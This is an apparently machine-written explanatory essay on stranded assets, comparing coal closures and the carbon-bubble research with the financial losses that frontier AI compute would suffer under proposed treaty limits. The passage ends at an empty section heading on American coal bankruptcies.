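# Stranded assets: what coal phase-outs and climate finance suggest for retiring frontier AI compute

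## What a stranded asset is, and why the question arises for AI compute

A stranded asset is one that loses much or all of its value before the end of its expected life. The standard example is a coal-fired power station that was expected to run for forty years but closes after twenty, because a new law forbids burning coal or because its electricity now sells for less than it costs to make. Climate finance researchers have studied such losses since 2011, beginning with the think tank Carbon Tracker. Several governments have since closed coal plants early, and only some compensated the owners.

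The question of stranded assets now arises for AI compute, the specialised chips, servers and data centres that companies use to train AI models and to run them (called inference). Several researchers have proposed international limits on frontier training, the building of the most capable new models. Such limits would leave some very expensive machines without the work their owners bought them for. No government has yet retired frontier AI capacity, so any lessons from coal come from a rather different industry.

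### How an asset strands

Benn, Bodnar and colleagues (2018), in *Managing the Coal Capital Transition*, surveyed coal closures for the Rocky Mountain Institute, an American energy non-profit. They count a plant as stranded once it can no longer earn the return its owner expected when investing, so a plant can be stranded while still running.

They separate regulatory stranding, where a law or rule cuts the plant's life short, from economic stranding, where the plant is still allowed to run but is no longer worth running. Economic stranding has at least two sources. One is competition from newer technology. By 2018, new wind, solar and gas plants in much of Europe and America could produce electricity more cheaply than new coal plants. The other is weak demand for the plant's electricity. India's coal plants ran at 77.5% of capacity on average in 2010 and at 59.9% in 2017, partly because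 their owners struggled to sign up buyers.

The causes of stranding overlap. A carbon tax is a law, but it works by making a plant unprofitable, and it may close only those plants that cheap gas had already weakened. This matters when an owner asks for compensation, because a government that pays for a plant gas would have closed anyway is paying for a loss it did not cause. The causes could overlap for AI chips too. A treaty could forbid their use, a newer chip could do the same work for less, or customers could want less AI than the builders hoped.

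### What an owner loses, and who pays

Book value is an asset's cost minus the depreciation charged so far. Depreciation spreads the cost over the years of expected use, so a plant halfway through its accounting life typically has about half its cost still on the books. If the owner closes it then, they write off the remaining half as an immediate loss. Book value is based on past spending, and anyone with the accounts can check it.

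Present value is what future sums are worth today after discounting at a yearly rate. At 7.5%, a billion dollars due in a year is worth about $0.93 billion now. The present value of a plant is the sum of its expected future earnings, each discounted to today. Forgone profit is then the profit the owner would have made if the asset had been allowed to keep running, minus what it can still earn.

Forgone profit is hard to agree on because it depends on a forecast, and the owner and the government will not make the same one. In 2011 Australia set aside AU$2 billion to pay for the closure of about two gigawatts of coal power and opened talks with the owners of five plants. The owners of Hazelwood valued that plant alone at AU$3 billion. According to Benn and colleagues, both sides had calculated present values but disagreed about the future of coal in the region. The government abandoned the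 talks in September 2012.

Whatever the size of the loss, shareholders bear it first, because they own only what is left after the company has paid its debts. Lenders lose next, once the asset is worth less than the debt and the borrower has nothing else to pay with. The public pays last, and only if a government or regulator steps in. A government can offer to pay for a closure, as Australia did, or rescue a lender. Where a regulator sets electricity prices, it can let the utility recover the cost of a closed plant from its customers.

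### Why anyone would retire frontier AI compute

The most detailed proposal for an international limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

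Developers already exceed this cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times as much compute. The full draft treaty of the same title (2025) defends the cap by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits that forced the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The parallel is only partly useful, because navies owned those ships outright and had no shareholders or lenders to worry about, whereas private investors own most AI compute, as they do many coal plants. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets".

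How much compute a treaty would affect depends heavily on where it sets the training threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four leave the threshold open, and the other four would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the lowest cap is a twentieth of that and the highest is fifty times it.

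A joint project would retire compute in a different way. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies work with companies to carry out frontier training in secure shared facilities. The project would start with a pilot, grow as the pilot justified more money, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. The main reward for joining would be access to advanced chips. Developers that joined could presumably bring their data centres, but those that stayed out, or that the governments kept out, would own clusters built for training that now happened elsewhere. They would have a grievance as competitors as well as a financial loss.

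Neither scheme is close to adoption, but the idea of slowing down has spread from outside critics to the companies themselves. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to support an international effort on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argued that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

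Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in November while rejecting a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it enough to steer. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and to set speed limits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one, and that Amodei would let the government block training runs. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two small steps by Anthropic itself, a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) and an experimental 14-day wait before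 it uses a new frontier model for capability research.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. As VandeHei and Allen report his argument, a large lab with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but a small firm with many custom models cannot. If he is right, the rules could strand small developers' compute without naming them. The charge seems weaker for rules that reach only frontier training, because Belfield expected a single run to cost billions of dollars before long, which would shut out nearly everyone even without the rules. It would be stronger if the rules spread to the smaller models Sacks had in mind. Congress had passed no such rules by early December 2026.

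### Three degrees of retirement

"Retiring" AI compute can mean halting new frontier training, moving the chips to inference, or shutting them down. Each option costs much more than the one before it.

A halt to new frontier training would restrict one use of the chips, and owners could still train smaller models, do permitted research and serve customers. Scher and colleagues envisage this kind of halt, as does Barnett (2026), from the same institute, in *The Closing Window*. Barnett would let inference on existing models continue because those models are not yet catastrophically dangerous, and also argues that training is easier to monitor. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch if they targeted training.

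If frontier training halted, a cluster that had done nothing else would move to inference, though it is an open question whether its chips can. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, and finds that the cost of delaying research depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. Gan takes both extremes of that range from an Anthropic filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" but also warns that the company could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

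A second difficulty would arise only if many owners turned their compute over to customers at once. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If that lab used all its compute for customers, it would more than triple the amount serving them. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so customers would buy some of the extra compute, but probably not at today's prices.

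A shutdown means turning off the chips. Barnett treats this as a last resort, for when rival states do not trust each other's monitoring and want inspectors to see that the machines have no power. It would also eliminate the income from inference. There is a safety argument for shutdown, however. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips could break the agreement quickly, while one that had scrapped its chips and the factories that make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips as a compromise between safety and the value of existing AI.

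### The example cluster

An invented example illustrates the differences. A cluster of AI chips in a rented building cost $10 billion. The owner depreciates it by $2 billion a year over five years, so after two years its book value is $6 billion. The owner still owes lenders $5 billion. For its remaining three years, the cluster would earn $3 billion a year if used for training, $2 billion if used for inference, or nothing if idle. These figures exclude rent, which the owner owes in every case.

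At a discount rate of 7.5%, with the money arriving at the end of each year, the present value of continued training is

3/1.075 + 3/1.075² + 3/1.075³ = 2.79 + 2.60 + 2.41 = $7.80 billion.

The same calculation gives $5.20 billion for inference and zero for an idle cluster. The table compares these values with the value the owner expected, the book value and the outstanding debt, all in billions of dollars.

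| Use in the last three years | Present value | Forgone profit | Book value lost | Lenders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | 7.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inference | 5.20 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 7.80 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

So a move to inference costs $2.60 billion, or $0.80 billion, or nothing, depending on whose loss one has in mind.

The $2.60 billion is forgone profit, the difference between the $7.80 billion the owner expected to earn and the $5.20 billion it can still earn under the law. An owner asking for compensation will start with this figure. The $0.80 billion is the part of the original spending that the owner can no longer recover, because the asset is on the books at $6 billion and will earn only $5.20 billion. The $1.80 billion between the two figures is profit the owner hoped for but had not yet made. Whether a government should pay for that is a political question.

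Lenders lose nothing, because $5.20 billion of earnings still covers the $5 billion debt. Shareholders bear the whole loss, as their stake falls from $2.80 billion to $0.20 billion. If the cluster has to shut down, shareholders lose the full $2.80 billion and lenders lose their $5 billion, assuming nobody will buy the chips and the lenders have no claim on the owner's other property. The rent is an additional loss.

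A delay matters much less than any of this. Running inference instead of training for six weeks would cost the cluster's owner about $0.12 billion.

However, lenders avoid a loss only while inference brings in at least $1.92 billion a year, just 4% below the assumed figure. The result also depends on the discount rate. If a nervous buyer required a 15% annual return, the cluster would be worth $4.57 billion for inference, and lenders who had to seize and sell it would lose $0.43 billion. Forgone profit at that rate would fall to $2.28 billion, so the owner would have a smaller claim even as lenders lost money.

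## Who has financed AI compute and who would bear the loss

The owner of the example cluster owed lenders $5 billion and also had to pay rent. In practice, the landlord has often borrowed against the promised rent, so a loss can pass through several companies before it reaches the savers whose money financed the cluster.

The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres (most lists include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), used to build mainly from their own cash flow. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) was published in January by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. It forecast that the size of the planned investment would push AI firms into debt, and that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders, would play a rapidly growing role. By October, another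 BIS bulletin, Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026), reported that a rising share of the spending was financed through long-term debt and "complex off-balance sheet arrangements".

### From a lease to a life insurer

The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. This ownership structure kept all of the debt off Meta's balance sheet (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

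In deals like this, the hyperscaler signs a contract to pay for the use of a building or chips for a number of years. A separate company, often one that exists only to own the project, borrows against that contract from banks, bond investors or private credit funds. The lenders care much more about the hyperscaler, which has to keep paying, than about the separate company, which may own nothing else. That is presumably why Hyperion's bonds received an A+ rating, well inside the range that rating agencies consider safe. The bonds yielded 6.58%.

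A project's funders are usually repaid in a set order. Suppose a $10 billion data centre is funded with $2 billion from shareholders, $2 billion from junior lenders and $6 billion from senior lenders, who have first claim on whatever it earns. If the tenant stops paying and the building sells for $7 billion, the senior lenders recover everything, the junior lenders get back $1 billion, and the shareholders get nothing. Junior lenders charge more interest because of this risk.

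The Federal Reserve looked closely at data-centre finance for the first time in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed found the riskier parts of the debt were held by high-yield bond funds (which lend to companies with weak credit ratings), life insurers, business development companies (American funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private lenders. Many of the people exposed to this debt therefore hold a life insurance policy or a share in a fund, and may not know that they have invested in data centres.

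Little of this appears in the hyperscaler's accounts. Under American rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when the asset goes into use. Until then, even a binding lease on a data centre under construction is an off-balance-sheet commitment. The European Central Bank (ECB), quoted by Lichtenberg, calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms".

If Meta had planned Hyperion for frontier training alone and a treaty then halted that training, Meta would presumably still owe the payments, since the treaty would not close the building. Meta's shareholders would bear the loss. The bondholders would lose only if Meta could not pay, or if its contract let it leave before the venture had repaid the bonds. A data centre that loses its purpose can still repay its debt if its tenant is a hyperscaler, but probably not if its tenant is a start-up with little other income.

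### Loans against chips

Chips are worse collateral than buildings because they lose most of their value within a few years. The ECB compared AI finance with the run-up to the 2008 crisis and found, among other similarities, that both involved loans that outlast the assets they financed. If chips are obsolete after three years, a lender with a five-year loan secured on them has little of value to seize in the last two.

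Makers of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, often give such lenders a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the chips are worth less than a set amount at a later date. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed sees these guarantees as one of the links between large technology companies and smaller firms with weaker credit. The large companies may have to absorb the smaller firms' losses, so they are more exposed than their balance sheets show.

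Suppose a small cloud company borrows $600 million to buy $1 billion of GPUs, and the chipmaker guarantees a resale value of $400 million after three years. If the company fails at that point and the chips sell for $300 million, the chipmaker pays $100 million. If a treaty has just moved many training clusters to inference and the chips sell for only $150 million, the chipmaker pays $250 million. If the treaty has instead shut the chips down, the chipmaker pays the full $400 million.

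The chipmaker would owe such sums to many lenders in the same months that its customers stopped ordering. The guarantee therefore protects a lender well when one borrower fails, but much less when every chip loses value at once. Treaty terms could add to lenders' losses. If large groups of chips had to stay in monitored facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, a lender that had seized ten thousand GPUs could sell them in bulk only to a buyer with such a facility.

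Lenders also cannot tell how much they would recover in a default if they cannot see which assets already back other loans. Constantin (2026) reports in *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* that the BIS, in its June annual report, listed poorly disclosed pledging of assets among the systemic risks of the AI boom.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer that then spends it on the supplier's products. A chipmaker might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which then orders $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the developer has its chips, but no money has come in from outside the two companies. Investors can learn very little from these sales about whether customers want AI. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard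 to gauge".

Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, measured how common this is, using investment deals from 2021 to 2025. AI firms received 55.2% of their investment from other AI firms. In 16.1% of these deals, which made up 46.4% of their value, the two firms also traded with each other. If the 55.2% is also a share of value, about a quarter of all the money invested in AI firms came from a supplier or customer in the same industry. The low share by number suggests that a few very large deals account for most of that money.

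The practice has ordinary explanations too. Frost and colleagues note that firms need to secure scarce inputs, and that outsiders find it difficult to judge an AI firm, though a trading partner can presumably do so more easily. They still conclude that circular relationships carry macroeconomic risks and make the industry's finances more opaque.

The shareholdings also affect reported profits. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the ECB, "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, and that Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. These stakes would complicate a joint project that left some developers out, because excluding a developer would also hurt its backers financially, and governments would want some of those backers in the project. For example, if the project included Amazon's and Alphabet's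 data centres but excluded Anthropic, the two companies would gain as members and lose as Anthropic's shareholders.

### What the central banks counted

According to the Fed's November report, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the 2023 total. About $1.1 trillion of such public debt was outstanding. Seven large firms had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets and more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, including over $1 trillion of leases that had not begun. The remaining commitments were residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, in which a buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it. The largest American bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved.

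Several of these figures count the same money, so their sum of more than $6 trillion is meaningless. The $680 billion is one year's new borrowing, most of which is presumably still outstanding and so included in the $1.1 trillion. A bank loan to a technology company counts in both the banks' $1 trillion and the company's debt. The banks' figure also includes lending to utilities and large technology firms with plenty of other business. A lease and the landlord's loan overlap as well, because the landlord repays the loan out of the rent.

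The $3 trillion is also undiscounted, which is why the Fed calls it "not directly comparable" with debt. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for fifteen years totals $15 billion undiscounted, but its present value at a 7.5% discount rate is about $8.8 billion. Guarantees inflate the total further, since a guarantor pays only if the asset falls short of the guaranteed value, and then only the shortfall. Lichtenberg reports that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the figure as a "potential maximum nominal value".

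Two other central banks published their own counts within a fortnight. The ECB counted only off-balance-sheet commitments, as of the second quarter of 2026. The Bank of England's figure, published on 26 November, is broader. It includes debt already issued as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the firms the figure covers and stresses that the figure is not a loss.

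| Central bank | Total | Firms | Includes debt already on the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | No |
| ECB | More than $4 trillion | The same seven and Anthropic | No |
| Bank of England | Slightly more than $4 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Yes |

Anthropic is a large addition to the ECB's list. Its securities filing in November disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is close to the difference between the ECB's total and the Fed's, but this may be a coincidence because the two banks used different methods and the filing came months after the ECB's cut-off.

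The same Fortune report gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17 billion. At that pace the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales, so the company needs to keep growing fast to meet them. Some of the money will presumably go to cloud and chip companies on the ECB's list. If so, the ECB's total includes both Anthropic's promise to pay a cloud company and that company's promise to pay a landlord for the building Anthropic will use.

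The central banks' percentages differ for similar reasons. The Fed found that advanced computing made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, or about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide. The Bank's figure leaves out chipmakers and data-centre operators.

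### The autumn fall in AI shares

AI investors lost a great deal of money in the autumn of 2026, although no government had limited training. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

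Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, which was the only worry about policy. Proposals to slow frontier development were public by then, so investors may have allowed for some chance of a limit, but other worries seem enough to explain the fall in tech stocks.

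In the week of 16 November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Another of the central banks' totals is also about $4 trillion, but it counts commitments, and the similarity is a coincidence. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified the share-price moves by cutting their borrowing, but that spillovers to other markets were limited.

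A $4 trillion loss did not set off a financial crisis, which is mildly reassuring. But shareholders bore that loss, and it did little to test the leases, loans and guarantees. The Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to sell in other markets, including government bonds.

### What a training limit would add

The loss caused by a training limit is what owners would lose with it minus what they would lose anyway. If weak demand had already cut the example cluster's training income to what it could earn from inference, a ban on frontier training would cost its owner nothing more. The ECB sees at least two ways earnings could disappoint without any new law, financing concerns and competition from cheaper AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

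For lenders, weak demand could well be worse than a halt to frontier training, because it would cut the revenue from existing models that helps developers pay the rent. A halt would leave that revenue in place, and might even prolong it, because no better model would replace the ones on sale. Prices might still fall as more compute moved to inference, but developers would no longer pay to train new frontier models, a large cost judging by the accounts Gan cites.

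Take-or-pay contracts could cancel most of that saving. A developer that has promised to buy compute for years must pay for it whether or not it is legally allowed to train. If it could not train, revenue from its existing models would have to cover a bill it had planned around future ones. In this case the limit would cause the loss, because the developer could default even if it sold as much as it had planned. Hyperscalers would face a similar problem with the $1 trillion of leases that have not begun, since some of that space is presumably for larger training runs, but they could afford the loss more easily.

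Shareholders would probably lose more than lenders from a halt. The ECB warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and a halt would rule out some of the future models behind those expectations. A full shutdown would be far worse for everyone. It would trigger every guarantee on the chips, whereas even a severe slump would leave most chips with some value.

The autumn fall in chip shares would also complicate any claim for compensation. A chipmaker or data-centre owner would want the government to value its business at October 2026 prices. Since chip shares then lost about a quarter of their value with no limit in place, a government that agreed would be paying for a loss it had not caused. Conversely, a government that announced a limit during a slump could blame the slump for losses the limit had caused. Both sides would be arguing about a forecast, as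 the Australian government and the owners of Hazelwood did.

### Grounds for calm

The companies with the largest commitments are some of the most profitable in the world. The Fed observed that hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need to issue debt until this year, and contrasted this with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Wang and Chen (2026) reach a similar view in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* after examining each layer of the industry separately. They find that the largest listed infrastructure firms have substantial support from revenue and margins, citing Nvidia's $81.6 billion of sales in a single quarter. They see bubble-like behaviour in highly valued private model developers, speculative data-center projects and AI application companies with thin profits. If they are right, a training limit would hit the weakest layers hardest, since model developers depend most on training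 new models.

However, cash flow is less reassuring than it was a year ago. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for AI-related capital spending in 2026. Borrowers had raised $680 billion by October, which is not far below that, although some of it may refinance old debt or pay for spending in later years.

Banks look fairly safe. The Fed called the American banking system sound and resilient, and it examines the large banks' exposures in its annual stress test. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, notes that regulatory capital, which absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors suffer, was close to record highs. The ECB does not consider euro area banks materially exposed to a fall in AI asset prices, though it warns that they have strong links to funds and insurers that might be.

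The ECB also simulated a severe shock to global private credit, including losses on risky corporate loans and a sell-off in shares and high-yield bonds. It found "limited" direct losses for euro area institutions, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Indirect losses were larger, especially for insurers and pension funds, as the prices of their other holdings fell.

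Officials and market participants grew more worried over the year. In January Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". By June the BIS was warning about circular deals and undisclosed pledges, and by November 20 of the 23 market contacts in a Fed survey named AI as a leading risk, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. The sample is small, and the contacts worried about AI share prices and uncertain returns but did not mention a treaty.

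Non-bank lenders are the greatest concern. 樊, citing the Fed's text, reports that leverage at life insurers is high by historical standards. Prices of business development companies have fallen, the companies have had net outflows, and funds in that sector continue to restrict withdrawals. Both groups hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt, so if a training limit led weaker tenants to default, the losses would reach lenders already under strain.

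## Carbon Tracker's carbon bubble and the American coal bankruptcies

To estimate what lenders would lose from a limit on AI training, we have to value assets under a law that nobody has passed. Carbon Tracker faced a similar problem with coal, oil and gas in 2011. Governments had agreed at Cancún the previous December to keep global warming below 2°C, but this did not require any company to leave fuel in the ground, and investors valued fossil fuel companies as if they would sell everything they had found. Carbon Tracker called this overvaluation a carbon bubble and compared it with the dot-com boom and the credit crunch. By April 2016, three of the four largest American coal miners had filed for bankruptcy, so the industry offers a rough test of the warning.

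### From a temperature limit to a share of reserves

Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total, called a carbon budget. Each budget comes with a probability of staying under the limit, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. A larger budget lowers that probability.

Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon* (2011) used a carbon budget from the Potsdam Institute, a German climate research centre. For an 80% chance of staying below 2°C of warming, the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050. It had emitted 321 billion in the first decade, which left 565 billion. Burning the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion tonnes, so companies and governments could burn only a fifth of them. The 200 largest listed fossil fuel companies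 held reserves worth 745 billion tonnes. If they could burn the same share, they could emit only 149 billion.

In *Unburnable Carbon 2013*, Leaton, Ranger and colleagues (2013) recalculated the carbon budget with climate modelling from the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics. They found a budget of 900 billion tonnes of CO2 to 2049 for an 80% chance of staying below 2°C and 1,075 billion for a 50% chance. The 80% budget is 60% larger than the 2011 budget for the same probability, although the world had emitted more in the meantime, because the researchers assumed deeper cuts in methane and other gases and more cooling from the particles that burning fuel puts into the air. Capturing CO2 at power stations and burying it would add only about 125 billion tonnes to the budget, even if governments and companies built some 3,800 such projects by 2050.

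Listed companies owned about a quarter of all reserves, so Leaton and colleagues allotted them a quarter of the carbon budget. That was 225 or 269 billion tonnes, against the 762 billion in their reserves. Even a 3°C limit would have let them burn less than half of their reserves. The exact share of unburnable carbon therefore depends on the modelling, but it was large regardless.

*Unburnable Carbon: Ten Years On* (Allen and Coffin, 2022) updated Carbon Tracker's figures. Listed companies now held reserves of 1,050 billion tonnes, about three times the remaining budget of about 320 billion for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C. In 2011 the ratio was 1.3. Part of the increase comes from listed reserves, which grew by nearly 40%, and part from the stricter target. For 2°C, Allen and Coffin put the budget at 1,070 billion tonnes, almost exactly what listed companies held.

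The table gives amounts in billions of tonnes of CO2. The last column assumes that every owner can burn the same share of its reserves.

| Year | Limit and chance of meeting it | Budget | All known reserves | Burnable share | Listed reserves | Listed companies' part of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2°C, 80% | 565 | 2,795 | 20% | 745 | 149 |
| 2013 | 2°C, 80% | 900 | 2,860 | 31% | 762 | 225 |
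| 2013 | 2°C, 50% | 1,075 | 2,860 | 38% | 762 | 269 |
| 2022 | 1.5°C, 66% | 320 | 3,700 | 9% | 1,050 | 91 |

Leaving 80% of the carbon in the ground need not destroy 80% of the companies' value, because coal accounted for 65% of the carbon in the world's reserves in 2011 but only 16% of the market value of the companies studied in 2013. But weak demand also lowers the price of the fuel that companies do sell. Leaton and colleagues cite an HSBC analysis in which oil fell to $50 a barrel and oil and gas companies lost 40% to 60% of their market value, mostly because of the lower price.

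### Would investors really lose?

An oil shareholder in 2011 could reasonably have answered that Shell and BP could sell all their proven reserves before the world used up the carbon budget. Shell had enough for 11.5 years of production and BP enough for about 13, while the budget would last 16 years at the expected rate of emissions. Discounting strengthens this argument. If a company earns the same profit every year forever, the first ten years account for 51% of its present value at a discount rate of 7.5%, and the first fifteen for 66%. At 10%, the figures are 61% and 76%.

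That still leaves a quarter to a half of the value in later years. Carbon Tracker cited work by McKinsey and the Carbon Trust that put more than half of a typical oil and gas company's value in year 11 and beyond. It also noted that when Shell cut its stated reserves by about 20% in January 2004, its shares fell 10% in a week, and inferred that reserves make up about half of an oil company's value. The Shell evidence is weak, since shareholders may have been reacting to a loss of confidence in its managers as well as to the smaller reserves.

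A company could avoid much of the loss if it stopped looking for new reserves. Instead, the 200 companies spent $674 billion in a year finding and developing reserves, about five times what they paid in dividends. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) uses an economic model to describe a more orderly response, in which firms facing a permanent climate rule cut both extraction and exploration, and the industry shrinks gradually.

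The bigger doubt was whether governments would enforce any budget. Leaton and colleagues answered that investors need not be sure. In their example a share is worth $100 if demand continues as before, $60 if the world limits warming to 4°C, and $40 if it limits warming to 2°C. An investor who gives these outcomes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% should pay

0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = $80.

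So even when a government will probably do nothing, the chance that it acts takes a fifth off the price. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on guessed probabilities, and for most of the next decade the sceptics seem to have guessed better. By 2022, according to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources* page, fossil fuel shares were soaring. Allen and Coffin also note that regulators had not adopted the main recommendation of 2011, that companies report the CO2 in their reserves.

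A threatened restriction that producers only half believe can enlarge the carbon bubble. *A Run on Fossil Fuel* (2024) models producers who expect a restriction at some uncertain future date. They pump faster while they can, and the extra supply lowers the value of the reserves, so estimates that ignore this reaction understate the bubble.

Leaton and colleagues estimate that governments own up to 90% of oil and gas reserves and about two-thirds of coal reserves. Private investors are still exposed, because no treaty has shared out the carbon budget equally and state companies in the Middle East own the cheapest oil. If those companies kept selling as demand fell, listed companies with expensive fields would lose more than a proportional share.

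### Who finally owns the losses

Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, estimated the losses in roughly that case. They assumed that investors expected policies leading to about 3.5°C of warming, then realised in 2022 that the European Union and East Asia would meet their net-zero promises, putting the world on course for 2°C. They compared the break-even prices of 43,439 oil and gas sites with the prices expected before and after, discounted the lost profits at 6% a year, and found a loss of $1.4 trillion. They counted only fifteen years of profits, so the result also gives shareholders reason to doubt that near-term earnings are safe.

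They then traced the loss through a network of 1.8 million companies. Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accounted for 39% of it, but companies with headquarters there accounted for 52% because they also own fields elsewhere. Listed oil and gas companies bore about $1 trillion of the loss, although state companies hold most of the world's reserves. Among the ultimate owners, governments bore 34% of the loss and private individuals more than half, many of them through funds and pensions.

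At 239 companies, the losses exceeded the shareholders' entire stake, by $129 billion in total. Once that stake is gone, lenders begin to lose money too, and these companies owed $361 billion. Banks had moderate exposure, while funds had much more, and pension funds' direct holdings accounted for $90 billion of the losses.

Semieniuk and colleagues compare losses of up to $681 billion at financial institutions with the $250 billion to $500 billion of mispriced subprime housing assets that financial companies held before the 2008 crisis. The comparison makes oil look more dangerous than it probably is. The $681 billion is an upper bound that adds up the loss at every institution along the chain, so one dollar of lost profit can count several times. Subprime losses also fell on banks that had borrowed heavily, whereas a pension fund can lose part of the value of its oil shares without defaulting.

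Rich countries could afford to compensate their investors, at a cost of 1% to 2% of GDP in most cases. The wealthiest tenth of American households hold about 82% of the American losses, and although these amount to only 0.4% of their net worth, some of them would lobby hard to be repaid. Semieniuk and colleagues treat the ability to compensate investors as a danger, because investors who expect a bailout have less reason to stop funding new wells. Data centre owners could reason the same way about a limit on training.

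### How the American coal companies failed

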